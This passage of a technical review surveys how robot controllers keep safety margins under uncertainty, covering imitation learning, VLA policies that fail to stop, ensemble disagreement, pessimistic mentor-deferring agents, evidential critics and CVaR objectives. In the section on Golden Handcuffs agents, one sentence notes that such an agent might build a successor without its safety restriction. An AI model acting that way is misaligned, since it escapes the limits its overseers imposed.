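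Designers can also directly reward the teacher for looking ahead. In *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2022) gave a racing drone's teacher a bonus for pointing its camera along the next stretch of the route. With the bonus, the camera-based student succeeded in all its runs on their hardest course, compared with 70% without it, but took 8.34 seconds instead of 7.66.

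The same drone shows that imitation can reduce a safety margin even when the student perceives its surroundings well. Small copying errors made the student cut corners, so it flew a shorter and riskier path than its teacher. Song and colleagues compensated with a fixed buffer, keeping more distance from obstacles than was strictly necessary. A teacher trained to be risk-averse can also pass on extra distance to its student.

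Other methods limit what the demonstrator knows. *RAIL* (2026) restricts a simulated teacher to information that the student could recover from its own observations. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with people. The demonstrators steered a robot to fit a peg into a hole, but the hole's shape was masked in their camera images, so they had to find the fit by trial and error. A policy trained on their demonstrations, with the images unmasked, coped better with new shapes than one that had copied fully informed demonstrators. The same approach worked in two maze games.

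Zisselman and colleagues also derived a bound on the cloned policy's shortfall on new tasks. One term grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of task-specific information the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. They measured success rather than clearance, but masking does add to the training data the kind of probing that ANYmal's fully informed teacher never had to show.

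### Whether robot policies slow down or stop when unsure

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is usually built on a model pretrained on images and text. Most VLA policies learn mainly by imitation. Many can represent several possible actions, so they are less likely to average them crudely, but their training demonstrations may still lack examples of stopping.

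Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends with the task done, and that some teams delete the moments when the robot stands still. They gave each of six trained policies an empty instruction 200 times in a simulated kitchen, and none held still in any episode. Five of the six completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model completed an unrelated task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

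All the policies still moved when told not to move if they had no task. Jang and colleagues then retrained one GR00T model three times, replacing 15% of the instructions with blank or meaningless ones and making holding still the correct action for them. The retrained models never completed a task with these instructions, though in two of the three the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes. They had learned to hold still for text that doesn't look like an instruction, which is much narrower than learning to stop when unsure.

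These experiments made the instruction uncertain, but not the view. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) disabled one of a simulated robot's two cameras by either turning its image black or freezing it on an old frame. The table gives results for π0.5, a widely used VLA policy, with the fault present from the start and 150 episodes per row. The movement column gives the average size of the policy's commands, in its own units.

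| Camera fault | Movement | Task success | Displaced another object | Sustained force above 100 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 0.58 | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera frozen | 0.71 | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 0.67 | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.65 | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

π0.5 did slow down somewhat. A black image reduced its movements by 12% or 24%, depending on the camera, and GR00T's by about a third. But neither policy stopped, and the frozen image, which led to far more forceful contact, slowed π0.5 by only 7% with the scene camera. A frozen frame looks like a normal one, so a policy has to notice that the picture no longer changes as the robot moves. Weaker commands may not be caution either. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) suggests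 that uncertainty can make a policy's actions inconsistent or unstable, and under blackout the policies in Suh and colleagues' tests switched more often between opening and closing the gripper.

Improving a policy's task success under a fault can remove what little restraint it had. When π0.5's scene image was black, Suh and colleagues replaced that image's features with average features from normal images. Success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which the robot displaced another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the black image had suppressed movement and that the policy may have treated the replacement as a valid view.

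A missing object doesn't reliably stop these policies either. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up. The arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper.

Robot developers adjust the speed of VLA policies mostly for reasons other than uncertain perception. *RePace* (2026) compares six ways of making these policies faster, which set the speed using factors such as the complexity of the motion, prediction error in training or a user's choice. It lists none of them as using the camera's current reliability. In *TempoVLA* (2026), a separate language model can choose the speed while the robot works. The language model is prompted to use the fastest setting by default and to "slow down only when truly necessary", mainly for precise contact.

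When robots do stop or ask, it is usually because designers added that behaviour outside the policy. Jang and colleagues tested a simple gate that compares the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. For five of the six policies, the gate stopped at least 96% of starts with blank or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of those with real instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, it let through 34% of episodes with a nonsense instruction and blocked 22% of those with a real one.

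*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds a separate vision-language model that checks the policy's proposed actions. Once calibrated, this model decides whether the robot should proceed, ask the user what they meant, or request retraining because the policy can't do the task. The robot in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) can ask a question, confirm an object, or move an obstacle, and it picks whichever action reduces its uncertainty most efficiently.

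*CalVLA* changes the policy itself by training its action probabilities on whether past attempts succeeded, which is information that demonstrations leave out. The training aims to make the policy less confident in attempts that will fail. A designer still has to decide what the robot does when its confidence drops, and *CalVLA* notes that giving failing attempts lower confidence than successful ones does not establish that intervening would help.

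## What happens on inputs unlike the training data

A reward or a demonstrator shapes a policy only in the situations that training includes. If a robot arm trained on 30 mm pillars encounters a 55 mm pillar, or a car trained on dry roads encounters snow, its behaviour depends on how its neural network extrapolates, unless the designer has built in some other response.

### Drift towards the best blind guess

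In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to move towards one constant answer. This was usually close to the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had no access to its input. Researchers had long expected less regular behaviour, with networks responding erratically to unfamiliar inputs and giving wrong answers with high confidence.

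The best guess a network can make without using its input depends on what it learns to predict. A network that assigns probabilities to labels should give each label its share of the training data. One trained with squared error should predict the average training value. One that predicts a bell curve should predict a curve wide enough to cover the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on blurred or noisy images, sketches, patients from other countries and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the networks' outputs were to the blind guess. This held for three loss functions and for both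 image and text networks. Networks that predicted a bell curve also predicted a wider one as the inputs became less familiar, so their outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to the few combinations of features that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those combinations poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving mostly the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced almost exactly the guess the network would make without seeing the input.

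They also found exceptions. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the blind guess. A network that estimated people's ages gave answers closer to the average when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they were speckled with noise, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. A network can therefore respond to an unfamiliar input as if it were strong evidence for a particular answer.

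*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the finding that networks drift to a constant output for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, but notes that other networks extend the last straight-line trend in their training data. It considers the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than a wildly wrong one.

### When the blind guess is cautious

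When a network's predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, it becomes more cautious if that constant favours a cautious action. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network earned 1 point for correctly naming the object in a photograph, lost 4 for a wrong name and got 0 for abstaining. They trained the network to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common objects, its best prediction without using the photograph is −3.5 points for every name and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the photographs, its predictions approached those values and it abstained more often.

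The reward predictor was compared with an ordinary classifier trained only to name the object. Abstaining was never the right answer in the classifier's training, so the guess it would make without seeing the image gave abstention no weight, and it almost never abstained. The two networks scored about equally on familiar images, but the reward predictor outscored the classifier by more as the images became less familiar.

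The predictions also have to drift far enough toward the blind guess, and a short calculation suggests how far. Suppose a network is sure of its answer on a familiar image, and its predictions then move a fraction $w$ of the way to the blind guess. In this task the predicted reward for its top name is $1 - 4.5w$, which falls below the reward for abstaining once $w$ exceeds 22%. In the digit task of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, a wrong digit scored 0 and asking for help scored 0.25. The blind guess there is 0.1 for each digit, so a network that reached it would also do better to ask for help. But the top digit's predicted reward is $1 - 0.9w$, which stays above 0.25 until $w$ reaches 83%. This may be why their network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

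Kang and colleagues left policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning to future work, so applying their findings to driving is an inference. Suppose a network learns to copy a driver's braking with squared error. The driver brakes at 4 m/s² in 5% of the training frames and holds a steady speed in the rest, so the best guess that ignores the input is to brake at 0.2 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s that fell back on this guess would need 100 seconds and a kilometre to stop. Training mostly on open road therefore favours driving on over stopping when the network falls back on this guess.

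A network that predicts collisions has the same weakness. If 2% of its training clips end in a crash, it predicts a 2% risk when the input gives it no useful information, however unfamiliar the scene is.

### Disagreement between networks as a warning

Designers can instead add a separate signal that an input is unfamiliar and make the robot respond to it. The usual signal is disagreement among a group of separately trained networks, called an ensemble. Training makes the networks agree on familiar inputs, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

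Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this disagreement to control a robot's speed. Their networks took a camera image and a planned movement and gave a score for how likely the movement was to end in a collision. Each network learned from a different random resample of the robot's experience. Kahn and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each pass and so produces further variation. The planner then calculated

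$$\tilde{P} = L(\bar{f} + \lambda s), \qquad \text{cost} = C_{\text{task}} + k\,\tilde{P}\,v^2.$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns a score into a probability. The robot's speed is $v$, and the designer chooses $\lambda$ and $k$. Disagreement raises the estimated collision risk $\tilde{P}$, and a higher risk increases the penalty on speed. At each step the planner compared a fixed list of movements and began the one with the lowest penalty.

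An invented example shows the effect. The target speed is 1.6 m/s, the task cost is the squared difference from that speed, $k$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 2. The average score is −3 in every row, and the risk does not depend on speed.

| Disagreement $s$ | Collision risk used | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.29 m/s |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 | 73% | 0.34 m/s |

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method, with 50 networks, on a simulated quadrotor learning to fly past a pillar. Without the disagreement term, the quadrotor learned to fly at nearly its target speed but had high-speed crashes while learning. With the term, it crashed at lower speeds, though setting $\lambda$ too high slowed its learning.

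A further experiment replaced $\lambda s$ with a constant, which amounts to a fixed buffer, to check whether disagreement mattered or any extra caution would have done as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed its task poorly. Raising the penalty for collisions didn't make training safer either. These results are direct evidence that the benefit came from caution that varied with the situation.

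The results were more modest on physical robots, where Kahn and colleagues could run only five networks fast enough. With the disagreement term, a quadrotor crashed less than without it, especially at high speed, but its final performance was worse. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but each version was trained only twice. Kahn and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates from a small number of networks are often inaccurate and that dropout tends to understate uncertainty.

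A later method, CARL, applies the idea to a robot trained in a simulator and then used in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained an ensemble of networks on toy cars between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide, then tested it on cars up to 0.20 wide. The planner lost points in proportion to the number of networks that predicted the car would touch the edge of the road. With a car 0.15 wide, it drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while a planner that used the same networks without the penalty clipped the corner. At 0.20, only the planner with the penalty completed the turn.

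CARL kept its safety margin with an unfamiliar car, whereas Hao's arm failed to keep its margin when the pillars thickened. But CARL had the advantages of training on a range of car widths and continuing to learn from the new car as it drove. Some of its margin may therefore come from the range of widths in training rather than from detecting that the car was unfamiliar.

CARL's performance also depended on labels that identify catastrophes. A variant without those labels judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. In a test with a running robot with a disabled joint, this variant scored about 750 points, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels.

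### Choosing for the worst of several reward functions

Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted caution to emerge without anyone telling the agent which actions or states are dangerous. They used the ensemble to represent different possible reward functions. All of them fit the familiar examples, but they can differ on new ones. The algorithm, called k-of-N, repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward networks from the ensemble.
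2. Calculate how well the current policy would score under each.
3. Keep the $k$ networks under which it scores worst.
4. Adjust the policy to score better under those $k$.

If $k$ equals $N$, the policy maximises average reward. If $k$ is 1 and $N$ is large, it optimises for something close to the worst case. The measure is closely related to conditional value at risk.

For example, suppose three networks predict the reward for calling a picture of a boot a "3". Two predict 0.6, and the third predicts 0.1 for "3" and every other digit. The average for "3" is 0.43, so a policy that maximises the average answers "3". A 1-of-3 policy asks for help instead, because the third network predicts only 0.1 for any digit, while all three predict 0.25 for asking. Their predictions for asking match because its reward was the same for every training image.

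Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks, enough for 100 rounds with $N = 20$. When the 1-of-20 policy was computed for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. The letters it answered tended to resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked for help on only 2% of familiar digits, so the added caution led to few unnecessary requests.

The same policy asked for help on only 29% of clothing pictures when it prepared for the whole collection at once. In that case, the algorithm picked the networks that were worst on average over the collection, and those networks could still make optimistic predictions for a particular picture. An agent that guards against a bad average can therefore be much less cautious in an individual case.

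The driving task in the same work is closer to the problem a robot faces. A simulated car on a two-lane road sees two spaces ahead but can travel three per step. It earns 1 point for each space forward, loses 2 points for each space of ditch it crosses, and loses points equal to twice its speed for driving over an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, so the car never learned what happens when it hits one on the road.

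When obstacles then appeared on the road, policies that maximised average reward almost always drove at full speed. The more weight a policy gave to the worst networks, the more slowly it drove and the fewer obstacles it hit. Some networks had generalised from obstacles in ditches to obstacles on the road, and their predictions were enough to slow the car down. If none had, nothing would have made the algorithm slow the car.

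Training on less data did not always make the policy more cautious about new inputs, although one would expect it to. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, preparing for the worst case no longer made the policy ask for help more often. The networks had seen too few examples to predict consistently that asking for help is reliably rewarded. With 10% of the digits, the policy was cautious again, even more so than with all of them. An agent therefore needs enough experience to recognise its safe option before uncertainty can lead it to choose that option.

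The method requires a known model of how the agent's actions change the world and handles uncertainty only about the rewards, so it would not cover the loss of grip in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' own example of a car in snow. It also stores a separate choice for every state, which is practical only when there are few states.

### Proofs that an agent will avoid unprecedented events

An ensemble contains only the models that training happens to produce. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what an agent could guarantee if it considered every model in a very large class. Their agent assigns each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\rho$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It can also hand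 a decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe.

The proof starts with any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot's first drive into deep water. For the true world $\mu$, the class also contains a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Past observations fit both worlds equally well, so if $\rho$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

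The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\rho}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start, and $c_E$ is the twin's starting probability divided by that of the true world. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider all but one ten-millionth of its belief. The designer does not have to describe $E$, or even think of it.

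Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite its pessimism, this agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and queries the mentor less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks at random between two actions, one of which yields twice the reward, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The guarantee requires demanding assumptions: the true world is in the agent's class of models, a computation of limited size can recognise the catastrophe, and the mentor does not cause it. Nobody can run the agent except with a very simple class of models, and Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which its performance approaches the mentor's.

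Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the range of rewards instead of searching for a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose by trying something new. It maximises ordinary expected reward, but hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. Even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward, it hands over control when it sees a probability of $2/(L+1)$ that rewards will stay at $-L$ permanently, which is 0.2% for $L = 999$.

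Their safety result is that the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

$K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the $L$ required to prevent it, so the guarantee covers simple events at a much smaller $L$ than complicated ones. A larger $L$ also extends the caution to events that have happened only a few times.

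This bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it does not depend on the probability the agent initially assigned to the true world. Ebtekar and Cohen also show that, among the first $T$ steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$.

This agent still depends on safe mentors and a model class that contains the true world, and no computer can run it exactly. It avoids harmless new events along with harmful ones, so it may never achieve something its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the same restriction. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge these limits. Both agents respond to novelty by avoiding it or deferring, and neither result shows how much more distance a robot should leave when passing an unfamiliar pillar.

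### When all the networks are wrong together

Practical systems rely on ensembles, and the main objection to them is Young's, that separately trained networks can agree and still be wrong. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A sine wave and a certain polynomial differ by less than 0.007 everywhere between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. If the measurements are noisy enough, no test within the original range can show which curve is right. If the training method favours one kind of curve, every network in an ensemble may learn it, and their agreement outside the range will not show that the curve is right.

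The drift that Kang and colleagues found suggests another way for this to happen, though they did not test ensembles. The best guess a network can make without seeing the input depends on the training data and the loss, which are nearly the same for every network in an ensemble. If the networks all drift towards that guess, they disagree less as the input becomes less familiar.

For a robot using Kahn and colleagues' formula, drift toward a blind guess of a 2% collision risk would make the scores cluster around −3.9. If the drift also cut the disagreement from 2 to 0.2, the planner would use a risk of about 3% and choose a speed of about 1.4 m/s, faster than in any row of the table above.

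In practice, ensembles often do disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' results with clothing and CARL's wider turns both depended on this disagreement. None of these experiments settles whether disagreement grows at first and shrinks only when inputs are very strange. If it does, a test on mildly unfamiliar inputs would make ensembles look more reliable than they are.

### A critic that reports its own evidence

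A recent alternative trains one network to estimate how much evidence supports its prediction. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use such an "evidential critic" to watch over a robot while it learns a task. For each action the robot proposes, the critic predicts the risk of a future safety violation and calculates the uncertainty of that prediction as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{b}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

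The network outputs all three quantities on the right. Roughly, $b$ reflects how scattered the outcomes are, while $\nu$ and $\alpha$ reflect how much evidence there is. Training penalises the critic for assigning high evidence to predictions that are far off. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot somewhere safer. Shithil and Liu trained that policy on human demonstrations of backing away from near failures, which ordinary task demonstrations leave out.

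They compared the critic with an ensemble on two simulated tasks (removing a block from a stack and placing a nut on a peg) and on a physical arm that inserts a USB connector. In the changed conditions, they altered the scene or layout, for example by adding distracting objects or moving cables. Each table cell gives the share of failed runs the method flagged and the share of safe runs it let through.

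| Task | Conditions | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Familiar | 86%, 95% | 92%, 94% |
| Block | Changed | 63%, 85% | 73%, 88% |
| Nut | Familiar | 39%, 89% | 66%, 83% |
| Nut | Changed | 34%, 85% | 48%, 83% |
| USB | Familiar | 82%, 75% | 82%, 86% |
| USB | Changed | 43%, 85% | 57%, 91% |

The ensemble missed more than half of the failures on the USB task once conditions changed, which supports the objection. SEVI still missed 43%. The ensemble's disagreement was still quite informative, though. Under changed conditions it scored 0.89, compared with 0.94 for SEVI, on a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates the relevant cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap in calibration error was larger, at 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.09 for SEVI.

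Letting uncertainty as well as predicted risk trigger the recovery policy made learning safer. On the USB task, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 32 when only predicted risk was used. Its final success rate was also higher, at 83% rather than 66%. The critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, and the ensemble took 8.2. When Shithil and Liu gave the critic more examples from one region of the task, its uncertainty there fell, as it should.

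Still, an evidential critic learns to estimate its uncertainty from its training data, so that estimate may also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Kahn and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 for networks that predict their own variance, since nothing in training forces the variance to be high on inputs the network has never seen. The tendency of networks to drift towards the guess they would make without seeing the input might help. Kang and colleagues found that networks trained to predict a spread tended to predict a wider one on unfamiliar inputs, although speckled images of faces were an exception. Nobody has shown that an evidential critic's evidence estimate falls on such inputs.

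### What a code committee would measure

Structural engineers set the margin for model error by measuring that error, as Slobbe and colleagues did for concrete shear. Kahn's $\lambda$ resembles the reliability index, since it sets how many standard deviations of disagreement the planner allows for. However, these are deviations in a collision score rather than a distance, and $\lambda$ is not derived from a target failure rate. Neither are $k$ and $N$ in Mohammedalamen's algorithm.

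Shithil and Liu come closest to calibration. They set the critic's thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and found that moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9 percentage points on every task. But with only 50 failures, an estimate that a critic catches 57% of them would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is as low as the Eurocodes' one in 14,000 would take about 42,000 runs without a failure.

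A robotics team could use the engineers' procedure at a smaller scale by keeping whole types of situation out of training, such as thick pillars or wet floors, and comparing the ensemble's errors there with the disagreement among its networks. If the errors were typically 2.5 times as large as the disagreement implied, the planner could multiply the disagreement by 2.5 before choosing a speed. Where the networks agree exactly, the scaled disagreement would still be zero, so the team would also need a minimum margin.

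The correction would hold only for the kinds of unfamiliar input the team had tested. For other kinds, a robot can fall back on a mentor or a recovery policy, but a recovery policy that is a trained network can also receive inputs unlike its training data.

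## Objectives that weight bad outcomes more heavily

An objective that maximises expected reward scores a certain 10 points the same as an even chance of 0 or 20. A risk-averse objective ranks the certain 10 higher because it gives bad outcomes extra weight. Designers can also use such an objective to widen a policy's safety margin, without a proximity penalty or a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

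The agent then needs to predict both the average and the spread of its results. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, which is the total reward from the current state onwards. Training uses these predictions to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, while the critic in distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns.

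In a common design, the critic predicts a list of quantiles of the return, from worst to best. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 200. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, the critic lowers its estimate by 0.9 of a step when a return is below it and raises it by 0.1 of a step when a return is above it. The estimate settles where 10% of returns fall below it.

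### Judging a route by its worst tenth

Suppose a robot can take two routes. Route A always returns 10 points. Route B returns 12, but has a 5% chance of a collision, which returns −20 instead. For route B, a critic with 200 quantiles should put 10 of them at −20 and 190 at 12. Their average is 10.4, so a policy that maximises expected return takes route B.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At a level of 0.1, it averages the lowest 20 quantiles. Half of those are −20 and half are 12, so their average is −4 and the robot takes route A. If the chance of a collision falls to 0.5%, only one of the lowest 20 quantiles is −20. Their average is then 10.4, and the robot takes route B.

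CVaR is one of a family of measures that reweight the quantiles with a distortion function $g$:

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\right)\right] z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th lowest of $N$ quantiles. If $g(\tau) = \tau$, every quantile has the same weight and $V$ is the ordinary average. Groom and colleagues compared two other choices:

$$g_{\text{CVaR}}(\tau) = \min\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\alpha},\, 1\right) \qquad\qquad g_{\text{Wang}}(\tau) = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \eta\bigr)$$

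CVaR at a level of 0.1 multiplies the probability of a rare collision by ten, so 5% counts as 50%. The Wang measure converts the probability to a position on the bell curve, shifts it by $\eta$ and converts it back. With $\eta = 1$, a 5% chance of collision counts as 26% and a 0.5% chance as 5.8%. Route B is then worth 3.7 points when the chance is 5% and 10.2 when it is 0.5%, so the robot makes the same choices as under CVaR. The Wang measure still gives some weight to good outcomes, and a negative $\eta$ makes the robot seek risk.

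### What the two measures do to a safety margin

Both measures have a simple effect on the robot arm that reaches past a pillar. As long as collisions are rarer than $\alpha$, CVaR has the same effect as raising the collision penalty from $C$ to $C/\alpha$. The Wang measure replaces the collision probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$ with $\Phi(\eta - m/\sigma)$, and the best margin becomes

$$m^*_{\text{Wang}} = m^* + \eta\,\sigma,$$

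where $m^*$ is the margin that maximises expected reward. A shift of 1 therefore adds exactly one standard deviation of sensor error to the margin. The table uses the same numbers as before, 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point per centimetre of detour.

| Sensor error $\sigma$ | Expected reward | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Wang, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 2 cm | 6.5 cm | 7.8 cm | 8.5 cm |
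| 5 cm | 14.8 cm | 18.3 cm | 19.8 cm |

Both measures widen the margin, but the arm still has a higher risk of collision as its sensing gets worse. Under CVaR, its collision rate rises from about one in 43,000 to one in 7,800 as the sensing error grows from 1 to 5 cm.

The benefit is larger when poor sensing is rare. For the arm that could not tell its 1% of poor passes from the clear ones, maximising expected reward gave a margin of 3.7 cm and collisions on 23% of the poor passes. Using CVaR at 0.1 raised the margin to 10.2 cm and cut those collisions to 2.1%, but it also raised the margin on clear passes to 10.2 cm, where 4.1 cm would be enough. The objective widened a fixed margin. The margin will vary with the uncertainty of each pass only if the inputs reveal that uncertainty. If training uses exact positions, the best margin is still zero under either objective.

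A designer could get the same margins as under CVaR by multiplying the collision penalty by ten. The two approaches differ when returns vary for reasons other than collisions, because the worst tenth of returns can then include slow trips as well as collisions.

### Why learning from the worst cases can stall

Early in training, an arm might hit the pillar on half its passes, so the worst tenth are all collisions. If it learns a longer, safer path that cuts collisions to 20% of passes, the worst tenth are still all collisions, and the extra length makes its score slightly worse. Reducing collisions doesn't improve CVaR at 0.1 until they fall below 10% of passes.

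*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) reports a related effect in a simulated four-legged robot. Two methods that maximised CVaR directly tended to learn less from successes because they gave high-return attempts little weight. Zeng and Dixit instead maximised expected return while requiring CVaR to stay above a threshold, which they raised as the policy improved. Their method improved more slowly at first than PPO, which maximises expected return, but reached comparable performance in the training environment. Under unfamiliar conditions, including changed terrain and sensor noise, its average and worst-case performance was nearly twice that of the baselines.

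### A mobile robot with an adjustable risk setting

Engineers have used distributional critics on several kinds of walking robot. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used a single number to set how much risk the ANYmal robot takes, and a 2025 method called ARC applied a distributional critic to humanoids. Groom and colleagues extended the approach to Toyota's HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm that perceives its surroundings through a depth camera, but they tested it only in simulation.

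The robot had two tasks. In the navigation task, it moved its gripper to a target point while avoiding fixed obstacles and a cylinder that moved at random. A collision ended the run. In the picking task, it lifted a cube from a table and held it at a target position. Knocking the cube out of reach or hitting something with the base ended the run.

Groom and colleagues first trained a teacher that received an exact scan of its surroundings and a risk setting. The setting changed at random during training, so one policy learned a range of behaviour that an operator can adjust while the robot works. The critic predicted the undistorted distribution of returns, and training applied the CVaR or Wang distortion to those predictions before using them to judge the teacher's actions. A student that received depth images of 87 by 58 pixels then learned to copy the teacher. Training a policy on depth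 images by reinforcement learning alone had failed, probably because rendering the images left too little memory for large training batches.

The risk setting changes how much collision risk the robot should accept under the same reward. In the navigation task, reaching the goal earned 30 times as many points as a collision lost. Counting only those two terms, a robot maximising expected reward does better moving than standing still unless its chance of a collision exceeds about 97%. At a CVaR level of 0.05, that threshold drops to 4.8%.

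Groom and colleagues ran 800 navigation trials for each policy and risk setting, 25 in each of 32 new environments. Judged by success rates and contact with the obstacles and the moving cylinder, the risk-aware students performed about as well overall as the risk-neutral ones. The gap in reward between teacher and student also stayed roughly constant across risk settings, which suggests that the student had copied the teacher's response to those settings. Penalties with low weights, such as those for acceleration, transferred less well. But comparable performance is weak evidence of a safety margin, and Groom and colleagues acknowledge that competing rewards can hide risk-aware behaviour in tasks this complex.

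The clearest sign of caution comes from a single arrangement of the picking task, with the cube near the edge of the robot's reach. Across 800 trials, risk-averse settings of the Wang measure gave better returns in the worst fifth of trials. Risk-seeking settings gave higher average returns but more variation, because the robot attempted its grasp sooner and sometimes gripped the cube badly. This shows a trade-off between speed and reliability, but it isn't evidence of how far the robot keeps from obstacles.

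Extreme settings worked poorly. Risk-aware behaviour weakened at Wang shifts of −1 and 1, the limits of the training range. CVaR levels below 0.05 severely reduced performance, which Groom and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates. With 200 quantiles, CVaR at a level of 0.01 is estimated from only two.

CVaR training failed completely on the picking task. Groom and colleagues cite the known difficulty of training with CVaR, and one likely reason is that CVaR gives no credit for early improvements. That can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary PPO also failed on the task, while distributional training succeeded both with the Wang measure and with no distortion.

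The experiments also could not show whether the robot becomes more careful when its camera gets worse, because the depth noise always had the same range, up to 10 cm either way. The critic's inputs had no sensor noise and included the cylinder's exact position, so its predictions could reflect the usual consequences of the policy's errors but not how reliable the current image was. The student may also have learned a margin suited to its teacher's exact scan.

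### Setting the risk level by hand

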